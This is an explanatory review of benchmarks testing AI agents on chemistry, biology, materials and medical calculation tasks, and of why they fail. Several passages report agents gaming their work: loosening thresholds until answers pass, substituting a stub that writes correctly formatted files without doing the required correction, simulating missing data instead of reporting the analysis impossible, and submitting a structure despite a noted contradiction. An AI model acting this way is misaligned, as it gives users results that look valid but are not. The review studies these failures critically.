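*MatOS* (2026), an October report from the AI Materials Team at Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, describes an agent system that stores tools, written procedures and domain knowledge for reuse. The team compared MatOS with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 42 public chemistry and materials cases from SciAgentGym. All three ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MatOS solved 25 cases and the other two solved 24 each.

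All three did far better than GPT-5 had done in these subjects. At GPT-5's success rates in chemistry and materials science, an agent would have solved about 15 of the 42. Models have probably improved, but these cases may be easier than the full set, and the MatOS team used its own grading.

The one-case gap is almost no evidence about whether stored domain knowledge helps. In one of the cases that separated the systems, agents had to calculate a rigidity index for three related molecules. MatOS used the benchmark's own tools and got an average of 82.28, which the graders marked correct. Codex CLI and Claude Code wrote their own scripts with RDKit, a standard chemistry package, and both got 81.12, which earned only partial credit. The 1.4% difference comes from how each agent obtained the molecules' shapes.

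The same report has a more informative result on pymatgen, the materials package on which GPT-4o-mini missed more than half of the required calls in ChemToolBench's chains. In the MatTools test, agents read pymatgen's documentation and wrote code to solve 49 problems. MatOS solved 48, Codex CLI 47 and Claude Code 44. The two tests are too different to measure progress precisely, but an agent with a recent model and the documentation can clearly use this very technical package.

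Every function the three agents wrote in that test ran without an error. The few failures concerned the meaning of the results. For example, Codex CLI calculated two series of values for a crystal defect and swapped their labels.

### When the agent writes code instead of calling fixed tools

Agents that write their own code have no list of tools to choose from. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, October 2026) tested such agents in biology. It has 97 tasks built from published studies, each with real data on genes, proteins or other molecules. The tasks are divided into 662 smaller questions, which the agent answers one after another in a single session. The slowest agent averaged 3.6 hours per task, and the agents used 103 specialised software packages in total.

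Programs score each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. They also look up synonyms in reference databases, so an agent can call the same gene CD274, PD-L1 or B7-H1 without losing marks. This avoids much of the naming problem that made the goat query fail, at least in the final answer.

Shaked and Nagisetty ran 12 models with and without feedback. Without feedback, the agent moved on after each answer. With feedback, an agent that scored below 0.7 was told that its answer had fallen short, but not why, and had up to three attempts in total. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.57 without feedback and 0.67 with it. The weakest model, Grok 4.3, went from 0.43 to 0.54.

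Guessing inflates the apparent gain from feedback, because some questions were multiple choice and agents tended to work through the options. On the other questions, agents reached 0.7 on 15–24% at the first attempt and on 22–34% within three attempts, so roughly one in ten failed answers became acceptable after two more tries. Even this probably overstates the improvement, because an agent can also loosen a threshold until its list passes, without correcting the analysis.

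Shaked and Nagisetty had Opus 5 read the failed attempts at 150 of the questions and sort them into categories. They found 12 recurring mistakes specific to bioinformatics, which accounted for 42% of the failures. Most of the rest were one-off mistakes. The categories correspond fairly well to the errors that agents make with fixed tools, and the table shows the rough matches.

| Mistake in the analysis | Equivalent with fixed tools | Example |
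|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | Wrong tool | Picking genes by keywords in their names instead of running the statistical test |
| Home-made method | Invented tool | Sorting genes with hand-written rules instead of a clustering program |
| Right method, wrong settings | Wrong argument value | Using p-values without correcting for the number of tests |
| Extra filters | Surplus argument | Adding cutoffs that the question didn't mention |
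| Wrong ranking | Wrong value for a "sort by" argument | Ranking genes by test score alone, so that genes active everywhere come first |
| Too many or too few results | Wrong value for a limit or threshold | Taking the same number of top genes from every group |
| Answer from memory | Omitted call | Writing a list of genes without opening the data |

Tool-selection and parameter-filling errors are as hard to tell apart here as they were with the gene databases. Shaked and Nagisetty count uncorrected p-values as a substituted procedure, but in many statistics packages the correction is a single argument, so leaving it out could also be a parameter-filling error.

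Writing code also removes safeguards. An agent gets an error if it calls a tool that doesn't exist, but if it writes its own substitute for a standard method, the code usually runs. It also has no schema to reject an extra filter. Mistakes that would cause an error in a fixed tool can therefore produce plausible results.

Submitting too much was the most common type of recurring mistake, making up 37–55% of the classified failures for every model except Grok 4.3, which often wrote answers from memory. In another 22–34%, the agent replaced the question's criterion with its own. Using a different procedure accounted for 10–16%, and submitting too little for 4–12%.

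A lack of specialised knowledge doesn't explain these figures very well. In the published example, the question about kidney cells gives how common a gene must be in the cells, the minimum change in its activity, the significance threshold, the ranking formula and the number of genes to report, so an agent only has to follow the instructions. The typical mistake is to add cutoffs for activity, detection and significance, as trained biologists often do by default. Agents that do this seem to know the field's habits and apply them where the instructions differ. This fits the second reading of Wu and colleagues' claim, in which a model's knowledge misleads it.

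Other questions are less explicit. Some ask for the few genes that distinguish each group of cells without saying how many to list, and the answer key contains whatever the published study reported. A list of 20 genes where the study had eight may be defensible. The sorting may also be less reliable than human judgement. Opus 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and Shaked and Nagisetty checked its consistency but did not compare its verdicts with those of human experts.

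### Choosing a method

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, based on published data or on scenarios from experts. The instructions describe the scientific problem, and the agent has to choose the analysis. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 57.4 out of 100, and Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 57.3. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the results, using criteria written by experts.

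Zhang and colleagues found that agents often knew the relevant science but did not turn it into the right procedure. One task involved magnetic hysteresis, in which a material's magnetisation depends on whether the magnetic field is rising or falling. The agents recognised this, but some made the elementary mistake of treating the measurements as an ordinary curve instead of separating the rising and falling branches.

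Agents also replaced established methods with their own scripts, especially when the proper software or data was missing. An agent in a cryo-electron microscopy task had to locate particles in images and correct for the microscope's optics. The specialised programs were unavailable, so it moved towards a lightweight substitute that could write files in the expected format without doing the correction. In a task on microbial proteins, the raw measurements were missing, so the agent simulated the quantities from sequence files. In both cases, the agent should have reported that the analysis wasn't possible. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

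The subjects rank in a different order than in SciAgentBench. Across the agents that ran in Claude Code, chemistry and materials science had the highest average, at 48, while biology and physics each averaged about 41. Materials science was the weakest subject in SciAgentBench. If some subjects were inherently harder for agents because of the knowledge they require, the order should be more stable.

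A study that measured knowledge separately supports the claim somewhat more. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a framework called Corral to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight kinds of scientific work. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times and also gave each model multiple-choice questions on the facts and reasoning that each kind of work requires.

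Scores on the factual quizzes were broadly consistent with scores on the tasks. On questions about molecular simulation, all three models scored 90–95%, and the best agents came close to full marks on simulation tasks with step-by-step guidance. On questions about identifying dissolved metals, Claude scored 70% and GPT-4o 25%, and even the strongest agent stayed below 60% on the hardest version of that task. This pattern would be expected if missing knowledge causes failures.

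However, identifying metals also requires an agent to design experiments and rule out alternatives, while a guided simulation mostly requires it to follow a procedure. Ríos-García and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. The models' reasoning scores accounted for 41% of the explained variation in success, and the kind of task and its scope for another 30%. But there were only three models, and one of them led on most of both the reasoning and the knowledge quizzes, so the effects of reasoning and knowledge are hard to tell apart.

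The Corral experiments also varied the detail in the tool descriptions, from a brief summary to full documentation with examples, error conditions and limitations. This accounted for only 0.1% of the explained variation. If agents were failing mainly because the tools' conventions were unfamiliar, fuller documentation should have helped more. An abstract describing an earlier version of Corral, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, reports that success depended heavily on how closely the tools' meaning matched the task. The leaked tool names in ChemToolBench would make its questions easier in the same way.

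Corral and SciWorkBench gave different results on how much the software around the model matters. In Corral, it accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation. In SciWorkBench, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47 in Claude Code and 33 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22 and 38. The results probably differ because Ríos-García and colleagues compared two simple loops in Corral that differ only in how the model writes its actions, whereas Claude Code and Codex are complete products. Zhang and colleagues also ran each combination in SciWorkBench only a limited number of times, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

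### Noticing that something is wrong

Ríos-García and colleagues labelled each step in a sample of runs with categories such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or revising a belief. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered evidence and then went on without using it. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of the runs, and it changed its mind because a result contradicted a belief in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time on 25 runs.

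In one of these runs, the agent proposed a molecular structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms at a certain place in the spectrum, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway.

These percentages don't correspond directly to failure rates. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks that involve carrying out a known procedure, and those are the tasks they did best. An agent that follows a correct recipe can succeed while ignoring most of what it observes. The habit probably does much more harm in tasks where the evidence determines the next step.

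Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the first part of an earlier run, including its tool calls and results, and had them continue from there. In procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results, and steps from a failed run did little harm, so agents seem able to recover from a poor start. When the task was to identify metals, work out structures or plan syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run.

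Zhang and colleagues saw a related weakness in self-checking. Agents mostly checked that their code ran and that they had produced the required files. In a task to work out a crystal's structure from X-ray data, an analyst who gets a chemically implausible result should revisit an earlier choice, such as the crystal's symmetry, but agents often kept refining the bad model.

### Simulations that run with the wrong settings

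Simulation programs are especially exposed to valid but wrong calls because they accept a wide range of settings and nearly always return numbers. Corral includes tasks in LAMMPS, a widely used program for molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of atoms step by step. One of its quiz questions describes a typical mistake. An agent simulates liquid silicon and measures how fast the atoms spread out. The usual method tracks the average squared distance of the atoms from their starting points and takes the diffusion coefficient D from the slope:

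$$\text{MSD}(t) = \langle |r(t) - r(0)|^2 \rangle, \qquad D = \frac{1}{6}\,\frac{d\,\text{MSD}}{dt}$$

The simulated box is tiny, so the program treats it as repeating in every direction, and an atom that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. LAMMPS can save the positions inside the box ("wrapped") or the positions the atoms would have reached without re-entering ("unwrapped"). If the agent saves wrapped positions, no atom ever seems to get far. In a cubic box of side L, an atom eventually becomes equally likely to be anywhere, whatever its starting point, and the average squared distance settles at

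$$3 \times \frac{L^2}{6} = \frac{L^2}{2}$$

In a box 20 ångströms wide, the mean squared displacement levels off at 200 square ångströms, however long the simulation runs. The slope is zero, and so is the calculated diffusion coefficient, which is impossible for a liquid. The simulation was fine, but the column names of the output file should have been "xu yu zu" instead of "x y z".

All three models scored 95% on the 20 reasoning questions about molecular simulation, so they can usually spot this kind of mistake when a question draws attention to it, but an agent in the middle of a task has to notice it unprompted. A benchmark that measured only execution success would pass the frozen liquid. Corral's scoring catches the effects of the mistake because it compares results with known physical values. For instance, the diffusion coefficient of molten silica has to be within 20% of the target.

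Agents can also misread the errors that LAMMPS does report. In one run, the agent supplied a directory where the program needed a file describing the forces between atoms. When LAMMPS later reported "lost atoms", the agent blamed the heating rate. Over three errors, it proposed six hypotheses and revised none of them.

Checks on the settings can mislead too. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks is a quantum simulation of electrons and protons moving together. Such simulations leave out small contributions to save time, so a careful researcher repeats them with less left out until the answer stops changing. The agent did this for several settings and got almost the same answer each time. That would normally be reassuring, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the settings were barely affecting the calculation. One way to test this would be to choose a setting so crude that the answer ought to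 change, and see whether it does.

In another task, an agent calculated the energy released or absorbed when a cobalt compound forms, using measurements of its weight and heat flow during heating. The result depended strongly on values the agent had assumed, including the oxygen pressure and a reference figure from the literature. A range of plausible values would have shown how uncertain the answer was, but the agent paid more attention to whether its files and plots were complete.

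## Experiments that supply the missing domain knowledge

The benchmarks so far compare subjects, tools or models, and several things change at once in each comparison. A more direct test is to give a model the knowledge it supposedly lacks and check whether the errors go away. Researchers have done this by training models on correct calls and by putting procedures or formulas in the prompt.

### Training on calls to biology databases

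The goat question comes from BioTool, which Gao and colleagues built for both training and testing models. It covers 34 tools with 124 functions from NCBI, Ensembl and the protein database UniProt. As with ChemToolBench, the calls came first. Gao and colleagues sampled calls and ran them, and OpenAI's o3 model then wrote questions that the results would answer. Another model and human reviewers removed the bad questions. Gao and colleagues trained small open models on a random four-fifths of the 7,040 questions and tested them on the other 1,408. They gave the larger commercial models only prompts, without this training.

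The table gives percentages of the test questions. The three error columns count only calls that failed to run, and one call can have several errors.

| Model | Wrong value | Extra argument | Missing argument | Calls that ran | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28.9 | 34.9 | 5.0 | 64.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 86.2 | 7.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 89.4 | 6.5 |
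| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 8.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 73.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 97.8 | 42.4 |

Training removed most of the errors, and a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed far larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that correct biomedical calls require specialised training that general training and prompting can't reliably replace.

GPT-5.1's results don't fit this explanation well. The untrained Qwen model surely has less biological knowledge than GPT-5.1, yet its calls failed less often. Almost all of GPT-5.1's failed calls contained an extra argument. About four-fifths of the failures were on NCBI's tools, where only 17% of its calls ran, compared with 98% on UniProt's. A lack of biological knowledge would probably have caused failures more evenly across the tools. GPT-5.1 may have tended to add settings that NCBI's interface rejects, which it might have corrected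 after one error message if the test had allowed retries.

The error columns also leave out valid but wrong calls. All of Claude's UniProt calls ran, so none counts as an error, although only 1.1% matched the reference. The exact-match score penalises wrong calls, but it also penalises good calls that differ from the reference.

### What exact match rewards

Gao and colleagues' instructions to o3 explain much of the low exact-match scores. They told o3 to turn numerical thresholds into adjectives and to leave out settings that merely make the output usable. One example turned a D′ threshold of 0.8 into "strong linkage". The goat question went through this process, so even a model that knew genetics well could not recover the reference call's threshold from the word "strong".

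The trained Qwen model's own threshold for that question was 0.8, the same as in the instructions. It may have learned from the training questions that Gao and colleagues usually used "strong" to mean 0.8.

UniProt questions have the same problem. In one example, a user asks for concise definitions of the major severe immunodeficiency disorders. The reference call searches for diseases with "immunodeficiency" and "severe" in their names, returns only the definitions, and sorts them by identifier. A call that also returned the diseases' names would be at least as useful but wouldn't match. Even the trained Qwen model matched the reference on only 9.3% of UniProt questions, though all its calls ran.

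The gap between Claude's 6.5% and the trained model's 42.4% therefore reflects at least two kinds of learning. The trained model learned useful database conventions, such as "capra_hircus" for goat, but it also learned which optional settings BioTool's reference calls tend to include, which would not help a biologist.

Gao and colleagues also trained Qwen on smaller amounts of data, which helps to separate learning identifier formats from learning biology. A tenth of the training set, about 560 examples, raised the share of calls that ran from 73% to 94%, which was most of the gain from the full set. It produced less than half of the full set's gain in exact match. With four or five examples per function, a model can learn how a database expects its identifiers to be written, but it can't learn much biology.

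In a harder test, Gao and colleagues split the data so that every function in the test set was new to the trained model.

| Model | Calls that ran | Exact match | Similarity to the reference result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.6 | 4.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 94.7 | 3.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 93.0 | 25.7 | 84.1 |

On the new functions, the trained model still had far more exact matches, but its lead over GPT-5.1-Codex in similarity shrank from 37 points to less than one. If training had taught it biology, it should have kept more of that lead. The new functions also weren't completely unfamiliar, because BioTool has families of similar functions, such as three for linkage disequilibrium, and a model trained on one could reuse its species names in another.

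GPT-5.1 did much better on this split than on the random one. NCBI accounts for only five of the 124 functions but about a third of the questions, so the new split may have moved many of the questions GPT-5.1 failed into the training set. Gao and colleagues don't give the untrained Qwen model's score on the new split, so it's unclear how training affected its performance on unfamiliar functions.

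They also asked two people with bioinformatics backgrounds to compare GPT-5.1's answers with and without BioTool's data. The judges preferred the answer with data in 75% of cases when the data came from the trained Qwen model's calls, and in 90% when it came from the reference calls. Many of the trained model's calls that didn't match the reference must therefore have returned useful data. But Gao and colleagues did not compare these answers with ones from GPT-5.1 making its own calls, so the experiment can't show that training Qwen to make the calls improved the answers.

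### Everyday and scientific training data

All of BioTool's training data concerned biology. Shen and colleagues varied the subject of the training data to see which subjects helped on SciAgentBench, their test of longer scientific tasks.

Shen and colleagues generated the scientific data from SciAgentGym's own tools. A program linked two tools whenever one could accept the type of output the other produced, then sampled chains of linked tools and ran them. A language model turned each chain into a written problem, hiding the intermediate results. When a call failed, the program corrected its arguments, ran it again and kept both attempts, so that the training data would include examples of recovery. They used the results to train Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model that can read images, and trained another version on data from everyday tools such as web search and calendars. The table gives the percentage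 of tasks that each version solved.

| Training data | Physics | Chemistry | Life sciences | Materials | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 23.4 |
| Everyday tools | 21.1 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Physics tools | 30.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 28.2 |
| Chemistry tools | 24.8 | 35.6 | 31.2 | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| All science tools | 33.0 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 9.1 | 30.1 |
| All science tools, no recovery examples | 30.5 | 26.4 | 26.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 |

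Training on everyday data lowered the overall score by 4.9 points, while training on scientific data raised it by 6.7. The 11.6-point gap between the two models equals about 30 of the 259 tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. Smaller differences are less reliable, especially in the life sciences and materials science, where one task is worth about three points. For example, chance could explain why the model trained on all the science tools did worse in materials science than the models trained only on physics or only on chemistry.

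The science-trained model had practised with tools from the same collection as the test, and its training examples ended with answers in the test's format. The result may therefore reflect this familiarity, and not only that scientific tools require knowledge that everyday tools don't teach. A fairer comparison would use scientific tools from outside SciAgentGym.

Training on one science also helped in others. Physics data raised the chemistry score by 2.9 points and the materials score by 10, and chemistry data raised the life sciences score by 7.1. Shared knowledge may explain some of these gains, since materials science draws on both physics and chemistry. But the gains in materials science come from only four or five tasks, and the gain in the life sciences from about two. Wu and colleagues' chemistry training also transferred to materials tools, apparently because the model had learned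 to finish its chains of calls.

Shen and colleagues argue that training on scientific data gives models general habits, such as checking constraints and keeping numbers precise. In their example, an agent has to find the largest safe load on a square frame of five steel rods when a force acts in one direction, then say what happens if the force reverses. The science-trained model called the right tool once for each direction and reported both loads, 68.9 and 194.9 kilonewtons. The model trained on everyday tools made the same two calls and several needless ones, but reported only the 68.9 kilonewton load.

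In that failure, the model used the right tool and arguments and had both numbers, but left one out of its answer, so extra engineering knowledge wouldn't have helped. The automatic grader marked the science-trained model's answer correct even though it doesn't match the reference. The model gave 68.9 for the original direction and 194.9 for the reverse, whereas the reference answer is 189.6 for the original direction and 68.9 for the reverse.

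The difference between 194.9 and 189.6 does involve specialised knowledge. The tool's figure matches Euler's formula for the load at which a slender rod buckles. The reference figure matches an empirical formula that engineers use for slightly stockier rods. An engineer might have questioned the tool's formula, but the model passed on the result.

Results without tools complicate the habits explanation. Scientific training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 4.9 points without tools and 6.7 points with them, so most of the improvement may have been in solving scientific problems generally, through better knowledge or reasoning. For a 4-billion-parameter version, the gains were 0.4 points without tools and 5.5 with them, so nearly all of the improvement came from using tools.

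The recovery examples most clearly teach a habit, and removing them cut the gain from 6.7 points to 3.2. Shen and colleagues call these examples essential, which is too strong for a difference of about nine tasks. Still, the result suggests that part of the gain did not come from scientific knowledge, since a model that learns to read an error message and change its arguments will do better with any tool that returns useful errors.

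### Written expert procedures

Training changes both a model's knowledge and its habits, so giving an unchanged model written instructions separates the two somewhat better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillsBench* with Skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. A Skill may also contain scripts, templates and worked examples.

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, and people wrote both the tasks and the Skills. Each Skill had to cover a class of problems, so Li and colleagues rejected any that contained a task's expected output or commands copied from its solution. They ran 18 combinations of models and agent software with and without the Skills, with three attempts per task. A program checked each final result.

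Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. The table's last column is the gain divided by the failure rate without Skills.

| Field | Tasks | Without Skills | With Skills | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 50% |
| Media and content | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 27% |
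| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 21% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 19% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 18% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 18% |

The difference in gains between fields is some of the best evidence that specialised knowledge matters. Natural science gained the most from added domain knowledge, while software engineering, where models have seen a great deal of relevant text, gained much less. Li and colleagues also attribute the difference to a shortage of specialised procedures in the models' training data.

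However, natural science was one of the easiest fields for agents without Skills. If the need for specialised knowledge made scientific work unusually error-prone, they should have scored low there, as they did in finance. The results better fit a more modest reading, that agents fail at many kinds of work for many reasons, and that a written procedure can fix an unusually large share of their failures in science. Even this is tentative, because there were only 14 science tasks.

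Li and colleagues also asked three of the agents to write their own Skills before starting. Their pass rates fell 8 to 11 points below their rates without Skills, whereas human-written Skills raised them by 18 to 25 points. This suggests that the human-written Skills contained something the models couldn't produce themselves. But some agents never opened their own Skills, writing them took effort away from the task, and some of the Skills contained errors stated with confidence. These errors are closer to the second reading of Wu and colleagues' claim, in which a model's knowledge misleads it.

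Several features of the design make the gain hard to attribute to knowledge alone:

- **Scripts:** Some of the most helpful Skills included ready-made scripts with sensible default settings. An agent that runs such a script doesn't have to choose a method or fill in most of the arguments, so its errors disappear whether or not it understands the procedure.
- **File formats:** Some Skills described the output format that the checking program needed. An agent can fail for want of that information while getting the science right.
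- **Task selection:** Li and colleagues dropped tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary sample of work.
- **Extra text:** A Skill makes the prompt longer, and Li and colleagues had no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length.

The pass rate also can't show which errors the Skills removed. A Skill might lead an agent to the right program, give it the right threshold or remind it to check its work, and all of these would look the same in the score.

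Agents did worse with Skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some Skills prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked, or steered the agent away from a better method. Compact and standard-length Skills improved performance by 19 to 22 points, but the most comprehensive ones improved it by only 0.7. These groups probably contain different tasks, so length may not explain the difference.

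*SkillsBench* has changed since its release, which makes later results hard to compare. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the current 87 tasks were among the 86 that an earlier study used, and some of those 79 have new instructions or Skills.

In this experiment, somebody had also already chosen the Skills for the task. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillBuffBench* that this gives an upper limit on the benefit. In practice, an agent has to recognise that one of its many installed Skills applies and pick it over similar ones, so it could make the same kind of selection error with Skills as with tools.

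Dong and colleagues plan to run each task without Skills, with hand-picked Skills, and with a whole library from which the agent must choose. The gap between the last two would measure how much worse agents perform when they must find the right Skill themselves. The four tasks so far come from materials science and biology, and include identifying a crystal from its X-ray pattern. The November 2026 version describes the design but has no results yet.

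### Putting the formula in the prompt

Medical calculators allow a cleaner test because the missing knowledge is a single formula or set of scoring rules. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 questions about 55 calculators that doctors use, for example to estimate the risk of a blood clot. Each question includes a patient's notes and names the score to calculate. The model has to recall the formula, find the patient's values and do the arithmetic. The formula corresponds to a tool and the patient's values to its arguments, although the model does the calculation itself.

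GPT-4 answered 37.9% of questions correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% after seeing one worked example for the same calculator. Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify its own wrong answers by their earliest mistake. Its classifications matched their judgement 89% of the time on a sample of 200.

| Earliest mistake | No example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rules | 35% | 20% |
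| Wrong values from the notes | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |
| **All wrong answers** | **62%** | **49%** |

The example removed a good part of the knowledge errors, as expected if missing knowledge caused them. It probably also exposed arithmetic mistakes that were already likely, rather than making GPT-4 worse at arithmetic. This classification doesn't count arithmetic mistakes in solutions that start with the wrong formula, so they appear only once the formula is right.

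The benefit also depended on what GPT-4 already knew. The example raised its accuracy by 25 points on diagnostic scores but only by 6 on physical measurements such as heart-rhythm intervals, where it was already right 71% of the time. Its accuracy fell slightly on drug doses and dates.

Two years later, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, put the calculator's full specification in the prompt, including the formula or scoring table, the definition of each input and the expected units. On a corrected version of the benchmark, GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. A related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the questions. Further advice on how to work through the problem changed the scores by at most 1.5 points, so the specification accounted for nearly all of the gain.

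Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that formula recall accounts for about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the patient's values for 3 to 5. The formula's contribution is uncertain because GLM-4.6V had access to Python and may have used it without being told to, which would have raised its starting score. Supplying the formula still had the largest effect of any knowledge supplied in these experiments.

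GPT-5.2 Thinking, using the specification, search and tools, then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had still got wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe judged only 29 of the remaining 58 to be likely mistakes by the model. The others had faulty reference answers or were ambiguous.

However, the specification came from the benchmark's own code, so it also showed the model which version of a formula the benchmark used. Several calculators have more than one valid version. The standard equation for kidney function, for instance, has a 2009 form and a 2021 form. A model that learned the older form may lose marks even if it has the relevant domain knowledge. As with the renamed gene MARCH1, what the model learned is out of date.

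### Errors in the experts' own knowledge

The reference answers in MedCalc-Bench have serious problems, which makes the 2024 results harder to interpret. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimated that at least 27% of the original test answers are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers several times without seeing the originals, then gave physicians 50 of the most disputed cases. The physicians agreed with the original answer in 20% of cases and with the new one in 74%. Because the cases were chosen this way, these two percentages don't describe the whole benchmark.

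Ye and colleagues estimate that scoring against the benchmark's original answers understated the accuracy of recent models by 16 to 23 points. Some of GPT-4's "knowledge errors" in 2024 may therefore have been correct uses of a rule that the benchmark applied wrongly. A worked example could also have raised GPT-4's score by showing it how the benchmark calculated its answers, including any mistakes.

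Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators themselves, and many of them look like the errors that agents make:

- A misspelt field name, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. The program ran without complaint, which makes this a silent failure.
- A measure of insulin resistance multiplied where it should have divided when converting units.
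- The molecular weight of bilirubin had two digits swapped, 548.66 instead of 584.66.
- The factor for converting a fentanyl patch to an equivalent dose of morphine was 0.13 instead of 2.4, an 18-fold error.

Medical experts had reviewed the benchmark, so specialised knowledge evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes. The mistakes are also a reason for caution about any experiment that supplies knowledge, because a model that follows a faulty formula can score well against a faulty answer.

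A model that can call a correct calculator doesn't need to know the formula. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, a post by the developers of OpenMedCalc, reports that accuracy rose from 33% to over 95% when models could call working calculators. The calculators also did the arithmetic, so the gain can't be credited to the formulas alone. But the result bears on Wu and colleagues' claim, because a good scientific tool contains much of the specialised knowledge that the task would otherwise require. The model still has to choose the tool and supply its inputs, which seems to have been fairly easy with these calculators.

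### Schemas, worked examples and checks

Better documentation supplies knowledge more cheaply than training, but the results vary. In Gurram's tests with everyday tools, adding the missing parameter schemas nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. In Corral's experiments on scientific work, fuller tool descriptions made almost no difference. Codex failed every gene-database task when given only written documentation, but did well on most of them after one worked example.

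These results are compatible if documentation helps mainly when it contains the fact the model lacks. The schemas listed parameter names that Gurram's models didn't know, and the specifications contained formulas that GLM-4.6V didn't reliably remember. A longer description that leaves out the database's naming convention won't help with the goat question, but one example containing "capra_hircus" probably would. Worked examples also show the model how to lay out a call, so they don't isolate the effect of knowledge as well as a bare formula does.

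Automatic checks can catch some errors without giving the model any knowledge in advance. BioTool's results suggest that even a perfect check for calls that won't run could have helped Claude 4.5 Sonnet on at most 10.6% of the questions and GPT-5.1 on at most 35.6%. It would miss a search with the wrong version of BLAST, because that search runs. A check on units or plausible ranges could catch a temperature in kelvin where the tool expects Celsius, but it can't determine what a user means by "strong" linkage.

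A check also helps only if the agent responds to it well. SciAgentGym's tools already validate their inputs and return detailed errors, but agents rarely succeeded when they retried a failed tool with new arguments. The recovery examples in Shen and colleagues' training helped, which suggests that models can learn to do better.

An agent can also look up some missing identifiers. BioTool includes one function that lists Ensembl's species and another that lists the populations for a species, so an agent allowed more than one call might have avoided both mistakes in the goat query.

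## Agents with and without tools: when a model trusts its memory instead

An agent that can look up a value won't always do so, because the model may already have one in memory. On the second reading of Wu and colleagues' claim, relying on memory leads agents to skip tools they need and to override correct results. Tools would then help less than they could, but they shouldn't lower performance, since a model that ignored its tools completely would score the same as it would without them.

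### Chemistry with and without tools

An early comparison in chemistry found that tools sometimes reduced performance. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 tools, including a search of the PubChem database, a Python interpreter and neural networks that predict reactions. They tested each model with and without the tools on 700 specialised tasks about molecules and reactions, and on three sets of exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes only four of the 14 kinds of specialised task.

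| Questions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialised tasks** | | | | |
| Name a molecule from its SMILES text | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Work back from a product to its ingredients | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| **Exam questions** | | | | |
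| School and college (MMLU) | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations (SciBench) | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate level (GPQA) | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

The gains on the specialised tasks are far too large to be luck. The losses on MMLU and GPQA are less certain, because those sets have only 70 and 93 questions. Each loss is only five to seven questions, though both models scored lower on both sets.

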